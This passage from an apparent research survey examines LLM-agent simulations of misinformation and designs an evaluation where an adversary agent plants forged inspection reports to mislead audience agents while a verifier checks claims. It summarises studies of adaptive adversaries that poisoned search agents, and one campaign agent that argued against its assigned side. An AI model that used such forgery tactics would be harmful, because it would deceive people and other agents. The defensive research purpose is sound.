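Only the Llama crowd clearly outperformed the human crowd, and a lead of five statements out of 70 could be due to chance. The agents also had some advantages. GPT-4o could see the statement when it wrote their summaries, and all the statements dated from 2022, so the fact-checkers' verdicts may have been in the models' training data.

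For a simulated public, the last column matters more. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Individual Llama agents were right about 93 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, their agreement would be about 0.74, so the actual figure of 0.88 suggests that they tended to make the same mistakes. Individual people were right about 72 per cent of the time, and their agreement was 0.15, compared with about 0.19 if their mistakes were independent.

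Averaging therefore raised the human crowd's accuracy from 72 to 89 per cent, but the Llama crowd's by only about 3 points. Personas did little to make the agents differ. Accuracy varied significantly with age and gender among people, but did not vary significantly with any of the traits tested among agents.

This consistency, though desirable in a fact-checker, leaves a simulated public with too few mistaken readers for a correction to persuade, and those few are mistaken about the same things.

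### Whether agents change their minds as people do

A correction works by changing beliefs, so the most relevant comparison is between how beliefs change in simulated people and in real ones. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their views again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, simulated each participant from a profile and the participant's real starting view.

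Five of the six models showed no statistically clear lean in either direction, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that test. The average error for an individual was 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They also gave too many neutral answers and couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. Adding demographic and personality details had no consistent effect on accuracy.

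The simulations failed when they didn't start from real people's views. This is a serious problem for simulations with many rounds, because each round starts from the views the last one produced. Even if the agents begin with real people's opinions, small errors can accumulate until later rounds start from unrealistic views, which Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift.

Groups of agents also differ from groups of people. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, collected discussions from 697 groups of four people on 107 controversial topics. Each person privately stated an opinion before and after chatting with the other three, one at a time. The researchers then had agents, each matched to one of the people, hold the same discussions. The agents' opinions converged much more strongly than the people's. Training three small models on the human conversations reduced this gap but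 didn't remove all the differences in how opinions changed.

Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier experiment, *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, using games in which six players tried to reach a consensus. The players were all people, all agents, or three of each. Agents stayed on topic better, but people found them less convincing and less confident than human players. A simulation in which agents persuade only agents would not show this difference.

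### Opinions that move without a campaign

Agents' opinions can shift even when nobody is trying to influence them. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* measured this baseline drift with 30 agents that wrote short opinions on eight claims, read the opinions of four other agents, and revised their own. Another model later scored each opinion from −1 (complete rejection) to +1 (complete acceptance). The starting attitudes were the same for every claim.

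With no campaign, the agents' average attitude moved by −0.15 for the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and by +0.15 for the true claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child mortality. An experimenter testing a fact-check on the MMR claim could therefore credit the fact-check with a change that would have happened anyway. Experimenters can correct for this by subtracting the change in a control run that has the same agents, network and starting attitudes but no campaign messages.

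When campaigns for and against the MMR claim were both active, drift accounted for about two fifths of the total change. Even without a campaign, opinions also became more alike, and their variance fell by 29 to 45 per cent, depending on the claim. Any drop in polarisation should therefore be compared with the same control.

Even a corrected figure can mislead if the agent running a campaign doesn't argue its assigned side. The agent instructed to promote the MMR claim argued against it in 97 per cent of its messages, so both campaigns were in effect opposing the claim. Researchers need to check for such reversals as well as for outright refusals.

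The experiment also tested when a campaign should send its messages. Each side could deliver 250 messages over 25 rounds, either early, late or throughout, followed by eight rounds without messages. The researchers used a contested claim about economic growth and carbon emissions, on which both sides mostly argued as instructed. The side promoting the claim did best when the two sides sent their messages at different times. It gained 0.15 by sending early against a late opponent, but only 0.06 when both sent early and 0.03 when both sent late.

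The opponent therefore wanted to spend at the same time as the promoter, while the promoter wanted to avoid a match. If both spent early, the promoter would do better to switch to late, the opponent would then follow, and so on. Whatever the two schedules were, at least one side could gain by changing its own. When the researchers replaced the agents with numerical opinions that followed a simple averaging rule, both sides did best to spend late.

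The evidence for the cycle is moderate. Most combinations had only eight runs, and the cycle appeared in 81 per cent of the resampled datasets used to estimate uncertainty. The early and late schedules showed the same pattern with another claim and another network. The paper explicitly limits its findings to artificial populations, and a health agency shouldn't plan its spending around them.

### How personas and networks change the result

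How far a simulated rumour spreads depends heavily on how researchers set up the simulation. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested four rumours, including one about a living dinosaur in Yellowstone National Park. In each of 500 steps, one agent read its feed, wrote a post for its friends, and marked which rumours it believed. Depending on the settings, the peak share of agents that believed a rumour ranged from zero to 83 per cent.

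When the researchers varied only the network, spread was highest, at up to 50 per cent, in a sparse "small-world" network, which has local clusters and a few long links. It was lower in a denser network copied from Facebook. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because agents with more friends see more opposing views. But the Facebook network had 168 agents and the others had 100, so over 500 steps each of its agents took about three turns instead of five. Agents changed their recorded beliefs only on their own turns, so having fewer turns may explain some of the difference.

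In another test, all four rumours spread when they started with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most often. Personas also mattered, largely because the prompts specified the behaviour. The most receptive agents were instructed to accept rumours easily despite doubts, and the least receptive to accept only confirmed information. The experiment shows that the model follows these instructions, but not how many people have either disposition.

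In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) passed ten news articles along chains of 30 GPT-4o agents, each of which rewrote the previous version. The agents played 21 personas, such as a medical expert, a young parent and a religious leader. After each rewrite, another model checked how many of ten factual questions the text still answered correctly. The researchers called a chain "propaganda" if it lost more than three correct answers on average.

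When every agent in a chain had the same persona, 66 of 210 chains reached this level. Experts and investigative journalists kept most facts, while young parents lost an average of 5.5. When the personas were mixed, 179 of 210 chains (85.2 per cent) reached it.

The word "propaganda" is misleading here because the score counts missing facts as well as false claims. A parent who leaves out four details while shortening an article would get the same score as one who invents four. The agents also had to rewrite every article, so the experiment doesn't measure whether they believed it or would have chosen to share it.

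The result for mixed chains may need no special explanation in terms of diversity. A fact normally survives only if every writer keeps it:

chance of survival = k₁ × k₂ × … × k₃₀

Here each k is the chance that one writer keeps the fact. In a chain of 30 medical experts, every k is high, but a mixed chain almost certainly includes some careless writers, and later writers see only what those writers left. Maurya and colleagues limited how often each persona could appear in a mixed chain, so none of the mixed chains could consist mostly of experts.

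### Which conclusions survive, and what would test the rest

When AI agents are themselves the systems being tested, the findings don't depend on whether the agents resemble people. For example, the network experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that one adversary can mislead a group of AI agents. Simulations can also reveal measurement problems, such as baseline drift, and show that a process is possible under stated rules. It is reasonable to conclude that a rumour can spread further when well-connected accounts are more active, since more readers then see it.

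Predictions about the public are much less reliable, including how many people would believe a rumour, which groups are most gullible, and which kind of fact-checking a platform should adopt. No simple correction factor can fix them, because agents err in both directions. The agents in *MOSAIC* seemed more cautious about false news than people are, whereas people resisted the planted article in *Synthetic Web* far better than the agents did.

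A paired experiment would give people and agents the same claims, evidence and corrections, and start each agent with its human counterpart's real opinion. The two groups would have to match in how much the correction changes their acceptance:

gap = (change in people's acceptance) − (change in agents' acceptance)

Suppose 40 per cent of both groups accept the claim about the bridge. A verifier then lowers acceptance to 30 per cent among people and 10 per cent among agents. The groups matched before the correction, but the simulation overestimated its effect threefold. Researchers should decide in advance how large a gap they can tolerate, because a small study can easily find no significant difference when a large one exists.

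Researchers should also test the agents' predictions on people and topics not used to tune them, as Chuang and colleagues did with their trained models. The predictions should be more accurate than a simple rule such as "nobody changes their mind", which can be hard to beat when most people keep their views. For claims that spread through discussion, the experiment needs whole groups of people, with separate measures of belief and sharing, and enough groups to compare how much their members disagree. Invented subjects such as the bridge are useful here too, because they avoid leaving participants with false beliefs about a real vaccine.

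## Running the whole evaluation: conditions, controls and statistics

A complete evaluation built on the bridge scenario needs five conditions, which differ only in who joins the audience. Every run has two invented bridges, one that passed its latest inspection and one that failed. An honest messenger always reports the failed inspection and attaches an engineer's genuine report. In the three attack conditions, an adversary also claims that the other bridge failed its inspection, and attaches a forged report in the same format. Four audience agents read the messages, discuss them for five rounds, and then say whether each bridge failed its inspection.

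### What each condition isolates

This table uses made-up percentages to show how the comparisons work.

| Condition | False claim accepted | True claim accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4% | 85% | 81 points |
| Attack alone | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Attack with an extra agent that cannot search | 33% | 72% | 39 points |
| Attack with verifier | 25% | 76% | 51 points |
| Verifier without attack | 3% | 82% | 79 points |

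The difference between the first two rows is the effect of the adversary. Acceptance of the false claim rises by 36 points, and acceptance of the true one falls by 5, possibly because the forgery made agents warier of genuine reports.

The runs should match as closely as possible across conditions, as they did in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*. Its researchers also scored opinions only after each run, so the scoring couldn't influence the agents. The campaigns' effects didn't fade on any of the eight topics in the rounds after the campaigns ended. The bridge evaluation should likewise continue for a few rounds after the adversary stops.

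If the adversary refuses or argues the wrong side more often in one condition than in another, the comparison between the two conditions is unfair. A simple precaution is to generate the adversary's opening message once per claim and reuse it in every attack condition.

The extra agent that cannot search is the control for the verifier. A verifier brings evidence, but it also adds another voice to the discussion, usually a cautious one. The control agent runs on the same model, has the same instructions to check claims, and posts the same number of messages, with the same length and timing. The audience sees the same title for both agents, since the label "fact-checker" may be persuasive on its own. In the table, the control agent lowers acceptance of the false claim by 7 points and of the true claim by 8, so it makes the audience more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. Adding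 search lowers acceptance of the false claim by another 8 points and recovers 4 of the 8 points lost on the true claim.

This control is needed because extra speakers can have a large effect even when they bring no new evidence. Yan and colleagues added three observers to the turnip discussions, which greatly reduced false majorities but did not help the groups find the truth. Without the control, an experimenter could easily attribute this kind of caution in the groups to the search tool.

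The last condition measures the verifier's effect when nobody is lying, which may be most of the time. In this condition, the verifier lowers true acceptance by 3 points and prevents almost nothing.

### The defence effect and its cost

The defence effect is the fall in false acceptance that the verifier brings about under attack:

defence effect = A(false, attack alone) − A(false, attack with verifier)

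The first part of its cost is the loss of true acceptance:

cost in true claims = A(true, attack alone) − A(true, attack with verifier)

In the example, the defence effect is 15 points and the drawback is 4 points. The defence also uses more tokens and adds delay. The token count should cover the whole group, because every audience agent reads what the verifier writes. If a verifier adds 20,000 tokens per run, 200 runs use 4 million extra tokens. A fall of 15 points across 800 audience judgements prevents 120 false acceptances, which works out to about 33,000 extra tokens for each.

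Delay is harder to express as one number because its importance depends on when the agents act. If the school bus leaves after round two, a correction in round three comes too late, even if all four agents reject the claim by round five. Evaluators should therefore record acceptance in every round and count the actions that agents take before the verifier's first message.

### Why one score is not enough

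Suppose each unchecked forgery has a 10 per cent chance of persuading a given agent, independently of the others, and checking a forgery removes its effect entirely. The share of agents that accept the claim then depends on both budgets.

| Forged reports | No checks | Five checks | Ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 65% | 41% | 0% |
| 25 | 93% | 88% | 79% |

The same five checks have a defence effect of 41 points against five forgeries, 24 against ten and 5 against twenty-five. A paper could truthfully report any of these as the verifier's score. Real curves will be less regular, but testing three adversary budgets and three verifier budgets would show roughly where the defence fails.

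The evaluation should also state the budgets in money. At the average costs that Huang and colleagues measured, five checks cost about as much as 60 forged articles, so in a table with equal numbers of checks and forgeries, the defender has far more to spend than the attacker.

Adversaries with similar budgets can still differ greatly in skill. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested search agents against an adversary that revised its strategies over three rounds after seeing which had worked. The agents' instructions were also updated with descriptions of strategies the adversary had already used. Without an attack, the model GLM-5.1 answered 92 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly. Its accuracy was 85 per cent against one fixed attack, 66 per cent against another, and 30 per cent in the first round against the adaptive adversary. Testing only the first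 fixed attack would have made the model look robust. By the third round GLM-5.1 had recovered to 79 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had fallen to 9 per cent, from 88 per cent without an attack.

The adaptive adversary reduced GLM-5.1's accuracy the most, but by the paper's measure of outright deception it succeeded in only 12 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the second fixed attack. This is probably because the researchers rewarded the adaptive adversary for paralysing the model as well as for deceiving it. An evaluation that measures how often a model accepts false claims needs an adversary that tries to maximise that rate.

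The evaluation also needs held-out adversaries, which nobody used while building or tuning the verifier. They should run on a different model and use strategies that the developers haven't seen. This matters most when the verifier and its adversary have learned from each other. In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (2025), a generator rewrites fake news to remove the mistakes that a detector's debate exposed, and the detector improves in response. Two such programs may become very good at beating each other without improving against unfamiliar opponents.

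### How many claims are enough

Suppose each condition has 200 unrelated claims, with one judgement per claim, and acceptance falls from 40 to 25 per cent. The uncertainty in the difference is:

standard error = √[0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200] ≈ 0.046

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 6 to 24 points. The verifier almost certainly helps, but it might prevent anywhere from a seventh to more than half of the false acceptances.

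The comparison with the control agent needs more claims because the difference is smaller. With the same number of claims, the interval for a fall from 33 to 25 per cent runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the search tool might contribute nothing. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size would require about 500 claims per condition. Researchers should choose the sample size for this comparison rather than for the larger overall effect.

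The claims also have to be different enough to count separately. If 200 claims use the same forged report and change only the name of the bridge, they are closer to one claim than to 200. A better set would include school closures, medicine recalls and other subjects, each with its own register.

Testing the same claims in every condition reduces the uncertainty at no extra cost, because some claims are simply more believable than others, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. Suppose that, of the same 200 claims, the verifier turns 36 acceptances into rejections and 6 rejections into acceptances. The fall is still 15 points, but the interval narrows to about 9 to 21:

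standard error = √[((36 + 6) ÷ 200 − 0.15²) ÷ 200] ≈ 0.031

### Votes that are not independent

Agents in the same run read the same messages and influence one another, so their votes tend to agree. If each run has m votes with correlation ρ between them, the votes are worth fewer independent ones:

effective number = total votes ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With 200 runs, five audience agents per run and a correlation of 0.5 between votes in the same run, the 1,000 votes carry about as much information as 333 independent votes. Using ten agents per run would raise that equivalent number only to about 364, and even an unlimited audience couldn't raise it above 400. Doubling the number of runs with five agents each would raise it to about 667. If the correlation is unknown or differs between conditions, researchers can calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole runs instead of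 single votes.

Shah and Ozgur show how much grouping related answers can widen an interval. GPT-5's accuracy with ordinary search results was 65.1 per cent, with an interval from 63.8 to 66.3 if one treats all 5,870 answers as independent. When they grouped the answers by invented world and repetition, the result was 65.3 per cent, plus or minus 3.0 points. One would expect an interval that wide from about 1,000 independent answers.

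Even that interval may be too narrow for a conclusion about new worlds, since the evaluation used only four worlds and every repetition used the same questions. If nearly all the variation between groups came from differences between worlds, the interval would be about plus or minus 17 points. Variation between worlds could therefore explain a 5-point difference between two verifiers, but not the 47-point fall caused by the planted article.

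The same formula applies to repeated runs of one claim with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. Five repeats of 200 claims provide much less information than 1,000 new claims if the repeats usually agree. Some repeats are still needed to distinguish a claim that persuades every group from one that persuades half of them by luck. Yan and colleagues ran each story once per model and condition, so their results estimate the average over 120 stories but do not show how much any one story's outcome varies. Becker and colleagues used three seeds in some conditions and sensibly averaged the results for each question before comparing conditions.

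A basic version of the bridge evaluation tests each of 200 pairs of claims in five conditions, which takes 1,000 runs. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* used a similar number, 992.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All these calculations assume that the judge makes no mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real acceptances it recognises, and its specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly labels as not accepting the claim. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

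corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reports 20 per cent acceptance, the corrected rate is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 17.6 per cent.

The judge's error rates are also estimates, based on a sample of answers that people have labelled. Suppose the 20 per cent comes from 200 judgements, and the error rates come from 100 human-labelled acceptances and 100 non-acceptances. The method of Lee and colleagues then gives an interval of about plus or minus 8 points around the corrected figure of 17.6 per cent, compared with 5.5 for the raw figure. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, because most answers in this example are not acceptances. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few answers of each kind first, perhaps ten, and using the results to decide how to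 divide the remaining labelling between the two kinds.

Too few labels can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset fell below zero.

A more serious problem arises if the judge's error rates differ between conditions. Agents probably quote the false claim more often when a verifier is present, in order to reject it, and the judge may mistake some of these quotations for acceptance. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.95 under attack alone but 0.75 with the verifier, while its sensitivity is 0.90 in both. If real acceptance falls from 40 to 25 per cent, measured acceptance rises from 39 to 41 per cent. Correcting both measured figures with the error rates from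 attack alone gives a slightly larger rise, from 40 to 43 per cent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind, in which judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler scored each judge by its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The bridge evaluation therefore needs human labels from every condition.

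The people who provide these labels should not know which condition an answer came from or what the judge decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which biases people towards agreeing with it. Evaluators should also publish both kinds of error, because they can partly cancel out in the overall rate. The paper's judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but the overall rate was off by only 4 points.

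### When every role runs on the same model

If the verifier and the audience run on the same model, a forgery that deceives one is more likely to deceive the other. Suppose each is wrong about 20 per cent of forgeries. With independent errors, both are wrong about 4 per cent of them. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12 per cent:

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

A judge that runs on the same model as the agents may make the same mistakes and so fail to catch theirs. Checking the judge with a second model helps only if the two models make different errors. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* used a second model to rescore 320 opinions, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with the originals. However, both models came from the same family, and nobody compared either set of scores with human judgements.

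Shah and Ozgur graded their agents with Claude Opus 4.1, which wasn't among the models they tested. But GPT-5 wrote the invented worlds, helped select the questions and then took the test. It may have found articles in its own style unusually convincing or unusually easy to understand, and the experiment can't show which, if either, happened. Becker and colleagues had two other models write false passages, and also paraphrased the original ones, to separate the effect of a model reading its own text from the effect of the text itself.

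A multi-agent evaluation can do something similar by swapping models between roles. Three models can fill the roles of adversary, verifier and audience in 27 ways, but nine well-chosen combinations are enough to test every pairing of models in any two roles once. If the defence effect is consistently smaller when the verifier and audience use the same model, a group with mixed models is probably safer than a group that uses only one. The judge should be a fourth model throughout.

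### Containing and releasing the falsehoods

The agents should search a saved collection of documents and have no way to publish, send email or reach the live web. This keeps the forgeries from misleading anyone outside the experiment. It also keeps the conditions comparable, because a live search engine could return different pages in each. A forgery left in the search index could affect later runs, so Shah and Ozgur removed the planted article after each run. Wang and colleagues built a search environment that adds forged documents to the search results without storing them in the collection.

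Researchers differ in what they release. Becker and colleagues published all 10,278 of their passages. Yan and colleagues printed the instructions they gave the lying agent, with a warning about misuse. Shah and Ozgur withheld part of their material because others could use the method to mass-produce plausible falsehoods.

If researchers withhold material, outsiders can't check whether the forgeries were false, or as persuasive as the researchers thought. Whether to publish it depends mostly on how people could misuse it elsewhere. A forged report about an invented bridge is nearly useless to a fraudster, but a polished forgery about a real vaccine is ready to use. The strategies that an adaptive adversary develops are riskier still, because they may work for claims that nobody has thought of yet. It makes sense to publish the invented registers, the scoring code and the audience's answers,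 and to share the strategies only with researchers who agree to protect them.

Publication can also spoil the test, because a future model trained on the bridge register can reject the false claim from memory. Evaluators can keep some claims private. They can also put a unique string of characters in every published file so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training data.

### The published studies compared

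*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* names multi-agent evaluation as one of the gaps in current methods. The table shows which parts of the full design each main experiment includes. True-claim controls are true claims or passages that the agents receive in the same way as the false ones.

| Study | Adaptive adversary | Verifier with tools | Several audience agents | Repeated rounds | True-claim controls |
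|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, *MOSAIC* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yan and colleagues | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Becker and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Deliberative Illusion* | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Xie and colleagues | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
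| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Liu, returned articles | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shah and Ozgur | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| *DRNOISE* | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Wan and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |

Some entries need explanation. The liars in the two discussion experiments can reword their messages but can't change their story. Yu and colleagues let every agent search but assigned no verifier. Xie and colleagues' message filter consulted a knowledge base they had prepared. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, both the adversary and the search agent's instructions changed from round to round, but no group discussed the answers.

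None of these studies has all five features. The closest, with four each, are *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, in which neither side can search, and *MOSAIC*, whose false posts come from a fixed collection. Neither is a sound test of a verifier, because the adversary in *Competing Influence* often refused to argue its side, and *MOSAIC* also told its agents to watch for misinformation whenever checking was on.

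*MOSAIC* also comes closest to comparing a verifier with a control agent that cannot search, because it ran the third-party checker both with and without web search. But that checker removed posts instead of joining the discussion, so the comparison can't show whether an audience finds a speaker with evidence more convincing than one without it.
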